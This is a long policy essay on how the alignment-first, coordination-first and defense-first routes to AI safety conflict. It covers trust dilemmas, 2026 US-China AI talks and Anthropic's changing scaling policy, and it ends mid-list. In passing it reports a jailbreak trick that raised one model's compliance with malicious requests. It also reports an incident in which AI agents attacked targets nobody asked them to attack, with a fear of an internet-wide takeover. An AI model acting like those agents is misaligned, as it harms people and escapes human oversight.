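# How pursuing one AI safety route can undermine another

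## The three routes and what counts as a conflict between them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. An AI that far surpasses people at all such work is usually called a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four ways this effort could end in catastrophe: people lose control of the systems, malicious or careless users cause mass harm with them, great powers go to war over them, or a regime uses them to make its rule permanent.

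People who take these dangers seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want to make the most powerful systems safe before anyone builds unsafe ones. Others want companies and governments to agree on limits, and a third group wants to strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents. One group's work can also make another's harder. For example, a company that races ahead for the sake of safety may destroy the trust that a treaty needs, and a treaty that restricts powerful AI may leave hospitals without the tools to protect their networks. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) describes the same problem outside AI, collecting cases from American health and environmental policy in which efforts to reduce one risk created new ones.

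### What each route needs

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. People on the **alignment-first route** try to reach or stay at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems and their developers, so that they can make powerful systems safe before others build unsafe ones. They need access to frontier models because a weaker model may not show the faults of a stronger one. They also need a safe lead, which is time to work on safety before a less careful rival catches up.

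The size of that lead depends heavily on politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a leading company two to nine months to spend on safety work, or one to three years if the US government secures the lead. With strong international cooperation, the figure rises to ten years. By these figures, an international agreement would give alignment research the most time, which is a reason not to assume that the routes inherently conflict.

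States can take the alignment-first route too. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its capabilities away from terrorists, avoid war, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home.

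The **coordination-first route** consists of agreements among companies or states to slow, limit or jointly govern AI development. A mild agreement might only involve pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. A strict one would halt frontier development.

Either way, the parties need some reason to believe each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were confident that its rival would too, but races because it isn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is based on the expectation that some actors will refuse to join and that even the willing ones won't trust each other. Verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement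 keep their promises, can replace some of the missing trust.

Coordination also works only if there are few enough actors to hold to an agreement. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the forecasting group recommends, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains why such a deal might work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could send every new chip to data centres that both sides audit. The group estimates that inspectors could also track down 98.5% of existing chips. The deal would stop working once someone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could then hide enough machines to do it.

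That is why supporters of agreements care so much about nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, and the chips, model weights and know-how behind them, from spreading to more actors. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

People on the **defense-first route** build and spread protections, such as patched software and faster vaccines, so that society can withstand misuse and accidents. Protective tools need to be widely available, because a patch protects only the people who install it. But many of these tools are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. A program that helps a bank's engineers find security holes will also help a thief find them. Barnett and Scher doubt that this route can contribute much to safety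 in any case, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

Few people follow only one route, so a conflict between routes is often a conflict within a single plan. In *AI 2040*, for example, the agreement provides time, and companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems then do alignment research for years.

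### An early attempt to weigh the strategies

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies for a world approaching transformative AI, which it defines as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

Under *strategic advantage*, the US or a coalition of allies formally or effectively nationalises its AI labs and builds aligned AI fast enough to dominate everyone else. Under *cooperative development*, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers use their systems to build defences, with no single actor in charge. Under a *global moratorium*, states slow or stop frontier development above some level of capability until alignment, governance or defences catch up.

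These strategies fit the three routes only loosely. Strategic advantage is the alignment-first route pursued by a state, and a moratorium is the strictest form of the coordination-first route. Cooperative development mixes coordination with defense. The comparison therefore includes no pure defense-first strategy, so it can't show how well defense would work without rules to back it up.

Martin and colleagues make the ranking depend on how many years remain and how hard alignment turns out to be. They score this difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal activity. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

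| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage; a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

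If decades remain, ordinary regulation and research have time to work, and an early race would only speed up AI progress and provoke rivals. If only a few years remain, the incentives to race or cheat are too strong for cooperative development, and a single dominant project could at least keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. But if alignment is close to impossible, it no longer matters who wins, a situation Martin and colleagues call a "suicide race".

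The table records the three researchers' judgement and is not based on a formal model or data set. They assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them, an assumption they call unrealistic. They think governments would adopt cooperative development most readily and a moratorium least readily.

Even so, the grid helps explain why strategists talk past each other, since much of their disagreement is about which cell we are in. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence around 2030 unless governments act, which puts the world in the left-hand column. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, which puts the world near the bottom of the grid, so they favour a halt.

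The paper's most useful point about conflicts between routes is that some switches are harder than others. A government that begins with cooperative development can tighten the rules into a moratorium or fall back on strategic advantage. A government that begins with strategic advantage will struggle to move the other way, because its race has already damaged the cooperation it would need. Switching from a moratorium to cooperative development may be feasible, but if chips kept improving while frontier research was paused, AI could advance very suddenly when the limits were lifted. Martin and colleagues also warn that a moratorium that is only partly effective may leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried one. If it slows the most careful developers more than the rest, they lose their lead and their defensive work.

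One of several online critics of the paper objected that its ranking treats timelines and the difficulty of alignment as known. Nobody knows either, the critic argued, and a misaligned superintelligence would be far worse than an unnecessary delay, so even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium. Those defending the paper conceded that a calculation with full probabilities would probably move in that direction, but replied that a failed moratorium can be just as catastrophic if it hands the lead to someone reckless. That seems right, but the strength of the reply depends on how likely a moratorium is to fail, and the paper gives no estimate.

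The same reader thought the paper too kind to strategic advantage, because that route makes sense only for someone confident of winning the race and that the winner will use the advantage well. Another commenter dismissed the moratorium as unworkable, arguing that a ban on large training runs buys a year or two at best because better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers. A defender of chip controls compared the task to regulating pseudoephedrine, the cold remedy from which criminals make methamphetamine. The reply was that some pseudoephedrine always leaks, and with AI a small leak could cause disaster.

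### Three ways for routes to collide

Martin and colleagues ask which strategy to choose. Whether choosing one must damage the others is a separate question, and the answer depends on the kind of conflict between them.

Sometimes two routes only compete for the same resource. A hardware engineer can spend next year on a lab's alignment experiments or on inspection equipment for a treaty, but money to hire a second engineer would allow both.

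In other cases, pursuing one route destroys something that another depends on. A race for a safe lead, for example, erodes the trust that an agreement requires. More funding won't resolve this kind of conflict, and it might speed up the race.

The routes can also conflict in their aims. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. It points out that widening the American lead over China looks less valuable to people who want to preserve an international balance of power. A change of method can't resolve that conflict, because one side wants the lead itself and the other objects to it. But the paper finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the nine views.

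With three routes there are six possible directions of harm. The table gives the main allegation for each.

| Source of the harm | Harm to alignment-first | Harm to coordination-first | Harm to defense-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment-first** | – | Racing for a safe lead erodes trust between rivals | Safer systems encourage faster development, which leaves society less time to adapt |
| **Coordination-first** | A pause keeps researchers from newer models and slows careful developers most | – | Limits on access keep protective tools from defenders |
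| **Defense-first** | Widely shared tools help less careful developers catch up | More actors hold dangerous capabilities, so an agreement has more parties to bind | – |

Some alleged harms don't fit the grid because they threaten a goal that all three routes share. For instance, *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

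### Testing an alleged conflict

It is easy to assert that one route undermines another and much harder to show that it must. Three questions help.

1. **Does the harm follow from the route's essential act, or from one way of carrying it out?** The essential act is working on frontier systems for the alignment-first route, binding developers to limits for the coordination-first route, and putting protective tools into many hands for the defense-first route. A lab can work at the frontier without telling the public that it must beat China.
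2. **Is there a substitute, and what does it cost?** The price may be money, delay or weaker protection, and it matters who pays.
3. **Has anyone observed the harm, or only predicted it?**

The first two answers determine the verdict. A conflict is *avoidable* if the harm comes from an optional method that people on the route can drop without losing much. It is *reducible* if a substitute lowers the harm but has real drawbacks. It is *unavoidable* if the harm follows from the essential act and no substitute lowers it much. A method that seemed optional counts as essential if every alternative to it fails.

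The "avoidable" category has a parallel in the debate over safety and innovation, though it may look suspiciously convenient. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Their institute, LawAI, concedes in its announcement of the essay that other safety measures do have downsides. Although this doesn't prove that any conflicts between the three routes can be fixed with little sacrifice, it suggests examining policies one at a time before accepting a general trade-off.

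Whether one route conflicts with another depends largely on how one describes what the route requires. If alignment researchers only need access to frontier models, a government could in principle arrange that access without anyone racing. But if they need to be ahead of everyone else, the route is much harder to separate from racing. A route's defenders tend to choose the narrow description and its critics the broad one, so a claim about whether two routes conflict means little unless it is clear which description is being used.

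The third answer determines how much confidence a verdict deserves. No one has tried a global moratorium on frontier AI, so the warning about one that only partly works is still a prediction. Formal models can show whether such a prediction follows from its assumptions, and cases such as nuclear arms control can show whether something similar has happened before. A harm already observed in AI development is stronger evidence than either. But the lack of an observed case is only weak evidence of safety when the harm would appear late or only once.

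## Does a national race for safe AI destroy the trust that agreements need?

American officials and AI companies often say that the US must stay ahead of China so that a careful country builds the most powerful systems first. Supporters of the coordination-first route reply that the effort to stay ahead ruins the chance of an agreement with China. Their argument has four premises:

1. A careful country needs a lead, because a country that is level with its rivals can't slow down for safety work without falling behind.
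2. Getting and keeping a lead means developing AI quickly and holding rivals back.
3. Rivals interpret this as a bid for dominance.
4. They then refuse to make agreements, or make them and cheat.

Supporters of racing base their own case on the first two premises. The last two are predictions about how governments react, and US-China relations in 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### The case for a national lead

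The best-known early statement of the case for a national race is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A country that came second would be at the winner's mercy. The essay also argued that a longer lead would be safer. If China were only months behind, the US would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with a lead of a year or two it could stop to fix faults. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US build AI with general human abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

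Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

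The essay's evidence that Chinese labs are less careful includes a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic's case also rests on its fear that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to automate repression and strengthen its army.

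The essay is unusually specific about the second premise. It treats computing power as the most important ingredient of AI and credits much of the American lead to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American AI chip designer. According to the essay, Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computing power in other countries and copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic wants the government to stop all three. It competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

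If Anthropic is right, a country can't easily accept the first two premises but reject holding rivals back. The US could try to stay ahead just by building faster, but according to the essay, its current lead is several months even with export controls.

However, the first premise has a gap, because a lead allows a country to slow down for safety but doesn't make it do so. If a country used its lead this way, the lead would shrink. In Anthropic's favourable future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so the US is not using the time that was supposed to justify the race.

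### How protection comes to look like a threat

The problem behind the third premise is what international-relations scholars call a **security dilemma**. The steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and their responses can leave everyone worse off, even if nobody has aggressive plans. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. Outsiders can't tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre whether the chips inside are training a model to patch software or to break into it.

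Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumption that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Nuclear powers currently deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would end that protection, so China and Russia would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival, whatever its purpose. They might sabotage it, or bomb the data centres and chip factories before it was finished.

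The two researchers see three ways for the US to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the racers much. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no one to race. The US might keep its project secret, but China could probably detect it from the electricity, equipment and researchers it used. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, but then the two countries would be so close that neither had time to spare for safety. The third possibility undermines the first premise, because a lead big enough to allow careful work would also alarm the country that is behind.

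This reasoning depends on AI giving the leading country a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and its benefits spread through many economies, other countries can keep up militarily. They then have less to fear from the leading country, but it also has less reason to race.

Trust also depends on what supporters of a lead say they want it for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI for "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official reading this has little reason to think the Americans only want extra months for safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

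Even so, Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable. They describe the choice facing two states, A and B, with the following payoffs, where a higher number is better and A's payoff comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can use these payoffs to calculate how much trust each state needs in the trust dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If A races, its expected payoff is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so A only needs to think there is about an 11% chance that B will do the same.

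That low threshold comes from the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman think a lone winner would still risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. If A values racing alone at 9, it needs to be more than 50% confident that B will cooperate. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which A races whatever it expects B to do. Supporters of racing and supporters of cooperation therefore disagree more about how good it would be to win than about game theory.

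Talk of a race can affect both numbers. A leader who keeps saying that the first country to build powerful AI "wins" tells rivals that winning alone is worth a lot, which makes them less confident that the leader will hold back. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such language could do harm even if no race existed, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) examines how far the rhetoric of an AI race matches reality. Anthropic also objects to the word "race", but because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

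### What the two governments did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the accusations the two countries exchanged before the Washington summit. The US accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, while China accused the US of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Trump argued that regulating AI would help China overtake the US.

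That month, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that slowing it worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that the US should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* said the essay was full of measures to contain China and called it a "Cold War playbook".

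This is close to what the third premise predicts. An American executive proposed cooperation and containment together, and Chinese officials and state media reacted to the containment. But public statements are also a way to bargain. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile to influence American policy, and they could have the same motive for calling the controls hostile. Not everyone with ties to the Chinese government reacted this way. In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

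At the Washington summit, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), while Trump resisted new limits. In Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump says he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

The two governments nevertheless agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House announced this on the night of 25 September, and China's foreign ministry issued its own statement the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would have to tell each other. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026), the Beijing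 analyst Wang Zichen saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship.

By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing cooperation and competition as compatible. He expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

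Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology. Earlier controls covered chip sales to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in foreign data centres, one of the loopholes Anthropic had wanted the government to close. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US saw a high risk of diversion to China.

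China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the US had departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The complaint about the consensus matters more for the fourth premise than the charge of coercion, because if Chinese leaders really believe that Washington breaks understandings within weeks, they have less reason to accept American promises in a later agreement. But China's objections were mostly about trade and the treatment of its companies, and they don't show that Beijing saw the rule as a bid for military dominance.

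Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued the rule. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government had explained how this would work. Both accounts come from television interviews with American leaders, so they are weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the written statements of September.

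### Who refused to make a deal?

The simplest form of the fourth premise didn't hold in 2026. China didn't leave talks on AI when the US tightened its chip controls. Xi met Trump three days later, and if the American accounts are right, the two leaders went slightly further than they had in September.

But these agreements required very little of either side. A country can set up a channel for reporting accidents without giving up any chips, and it can promise human involvement in military decisions without slowing its AI research. China's acceptance of such measures is weak evidence about whether it would accept a cap on its most capable models or inspectors in its data centres. The record doesn't test the prediction about cheating either. Chinese companies have evaded American export controls, but China never agreed to those controls, and the two countries have no agreed limits on AI development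 to break.

The United States, which had the lead, was more reluctant than China to accept limits. In September, Trump hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. In Shenzhen, he again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Under the four-premise argument, a race would block agreements by making the rival suspicious. In 2026, the race seems to have blocked stricter agreements at least partly by making the leading country unwilling to accept limits.

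This doesn't prove that China would have agreed to more. Xi could safely call for strong safeguards if he expected Trump to refuse them, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in slowing the one ahead.

Nobody observed how the same talks would have gone without a race. A new chip rule came between the September and November summits, but the US had been restricting chip sales to China for years before either one, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of having no race. Both summits also covered tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments, and either government might have kept talking about AI to protect a trade deal. Without the race, the two countries might have agreed to much more. They might also have seen no need for an incident channel, since each wanted one partly because the other was building powerful AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip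 curbs to test the improvement in relations, and damage of that kind could take months to appear.

### Can a lead buy an agreement?

Supporters of a national lead reply that a country that is ahead can get a better agreement. Anthropic says that the prospects for safety talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the favourable future it describes, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Aschenbrenner imagined that once the US was clearly going to win, it would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI, because it would have no better option.

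This argument has some merit. In the table of payoffs, a state that expects to lose the race gains less from racing, so it needs less trust before it will hold back. A leader also has something to trade. The US, for example, could offer to ease its chip controls in exchange for limits it can verify.

But a lead also gives the US less reason to accept limits on itself, because the surer it is of winning, the more it expects to gain from racing. Trump's resistance to guardrails fits this pattern, although he also had other reasons for opposing strict AI regulation. The leverage argument therefore holds only if a government works hard to get ahead and is then willing to give up part of what it has gained.

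Aschenbrenner's bargain also requires China to believe that the US would keep its promises after winning, when China could no longer enforce them. A lead that large may reduce the US's need to trust China, but it would require China to trust the US almost completely. Katzke and Futerman's analysis suggests that the losing side might prefer to attack or sabotage the project before the winner finishes it.

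The United States may also lose some of its leverage from chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If so, export controls will remain a strong bargaining tool for some time, but each successful Chinese chip will make the American offer less valuable.

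The events of 2026 don't settle whether leverage works, because the US didn't use it to obtain limits on AI. Neither summit produced a trade of chips for restraint. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Making agreements without much trust

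Another reply is that racing does damage trust, but agreements don't need much of it. Enemies have often made deals when both sides stood to gain and could check each other's compliance. In 1990, the US and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on reducing the incentives for a nuclear first strike, after four decades of threatening each other with nuclear weapons. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

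The payoffs above show why verification helps. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, because it finds out too late. Suppose inspections would expose a secret project early enough for the first state to start racing too and get 1 instead. Holding back is now worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*, while racing is still worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if there is any chance that the rival will do the same. Good verification can replace nearly all the trust needed in this game, though it is harder to say whether anyone could build it for AI.

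Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the wider economy. That was a reasonable guess in 2024 but looks doubtful now, because the companies working towards superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from an ordinary product line.

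Trust still matters when an agreement can be verified. A government has to let the inspectors in, and will be slow to do so if it suspects them of looking for secrets or targets. Inspectors can confirm that a country is keeping its promises today, but not that it will stay in the agreement next year. And if the country in the lead thinks winning alone is better than everyone holding back, inspections won't give it a reason to stop.

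Whether a national race for safe AI destroys trust therefore depends on how a country gets its lead and what it wants the lead for. The harm from triumphant talk about winning is avoidable, because the US could stop describing AI as a contest for dominance without losing any chips or researchers.

The conflict over export controls is *reducible*. The US could announce in advance which limits and inspections would lead it to relax particular controls, so that China had something to gain by cooperating. Relaxing them would give up part of the American lead, and the US might not be able to regain it if China cheated. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence at best, since no such offer was tested at the summits of 2026.

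The conflict is unavoidable when a country wants a permanent and decisive advantage, because its rival then has good reason to fear the outcome, no matter how considerately the leader acts. But a country that mainly wants time for safety work should be willing to trade its lead for an agreement it can check, because Greenblatt estimates that strong international cooperation would provide far more of that time than a national lead.

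## Can companies that raced lead a slowdown?

Private companies do most of the racing to develop AI, and some of their leaders joined the race because they feared what careless developers would build. In September 2026, the chief executives of three of these companies called for AI development to slow down. Because their companies lead the AI race, rivals and governments could take the call seriously or find it hard to believe.

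### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that Anthropic's founders saw two bad options. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. They set out to show that a company could be careful and still make money, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", as opposed to a race to the bottom, where companies drop precautions to keep up with each other.

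Under this theory, a safety-minded company at the frontier can study the strongest models directly and warn governments about what it finds. It can also set norms, which is the part of the theory with the best evidence. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. They add that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

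The policy also changed Anthropic's own behaviour. To comply with it, the company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025.

The plan to persuade governments went less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would convince others to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't say the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, Anthropic says, American policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

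### Each careful company added a competitor

Critics of the theory point to how the leading companies began. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

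To limit the damage a race could do, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AI with general human abilities first. But Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. None of the earlier companies dropped out of the race when a supposedly more careful one joined.

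*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine how likely a disaster is. In the model, extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Each extra company is also one more party that an agreement has to bind.

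Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders would otherwise have worked for a less careful developer, and that the race would have happened anyway. The company's early history gives them some support. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November and set off a commercial race. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Its restraint had lasted only about a year and hadn't prevented the race.

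### From a promise to pause to a call for pacing

Until 2026, Anthropic described its scaling policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It removed that commitment on 24 February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

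The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and lost some people's trust as a result. They also fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Even so, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and they note that its existing safeguards stayed in place.

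Under the February policy, Anthropic would still delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.** It will wait until its own are at least as good.

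This leaves out a close race against at least one careless competitor, the situation the race to the top was supposed to improve. A company can set an example with safeguards it can maintain on its own, but Anthropic no longer promises to set one by stopping. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the July version still had an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

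On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own successors. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In an internal poll, researchers estimated their own output at about four times what it would be without AI, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

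In its report, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the *option* of slowing or pausing AI development, and that it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) overstated this by describing the report as urging an industry-wide pause. A pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would mostly just change who was in front.

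Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the warning came from one of the fastest-moving frontier AI companies. Also in June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signers included senior leaders, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies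 to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

The pressure grew in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

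Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, gave two reasons for changing course. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building new ones. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that even one or two extra years for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

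The essay proposed three steps:

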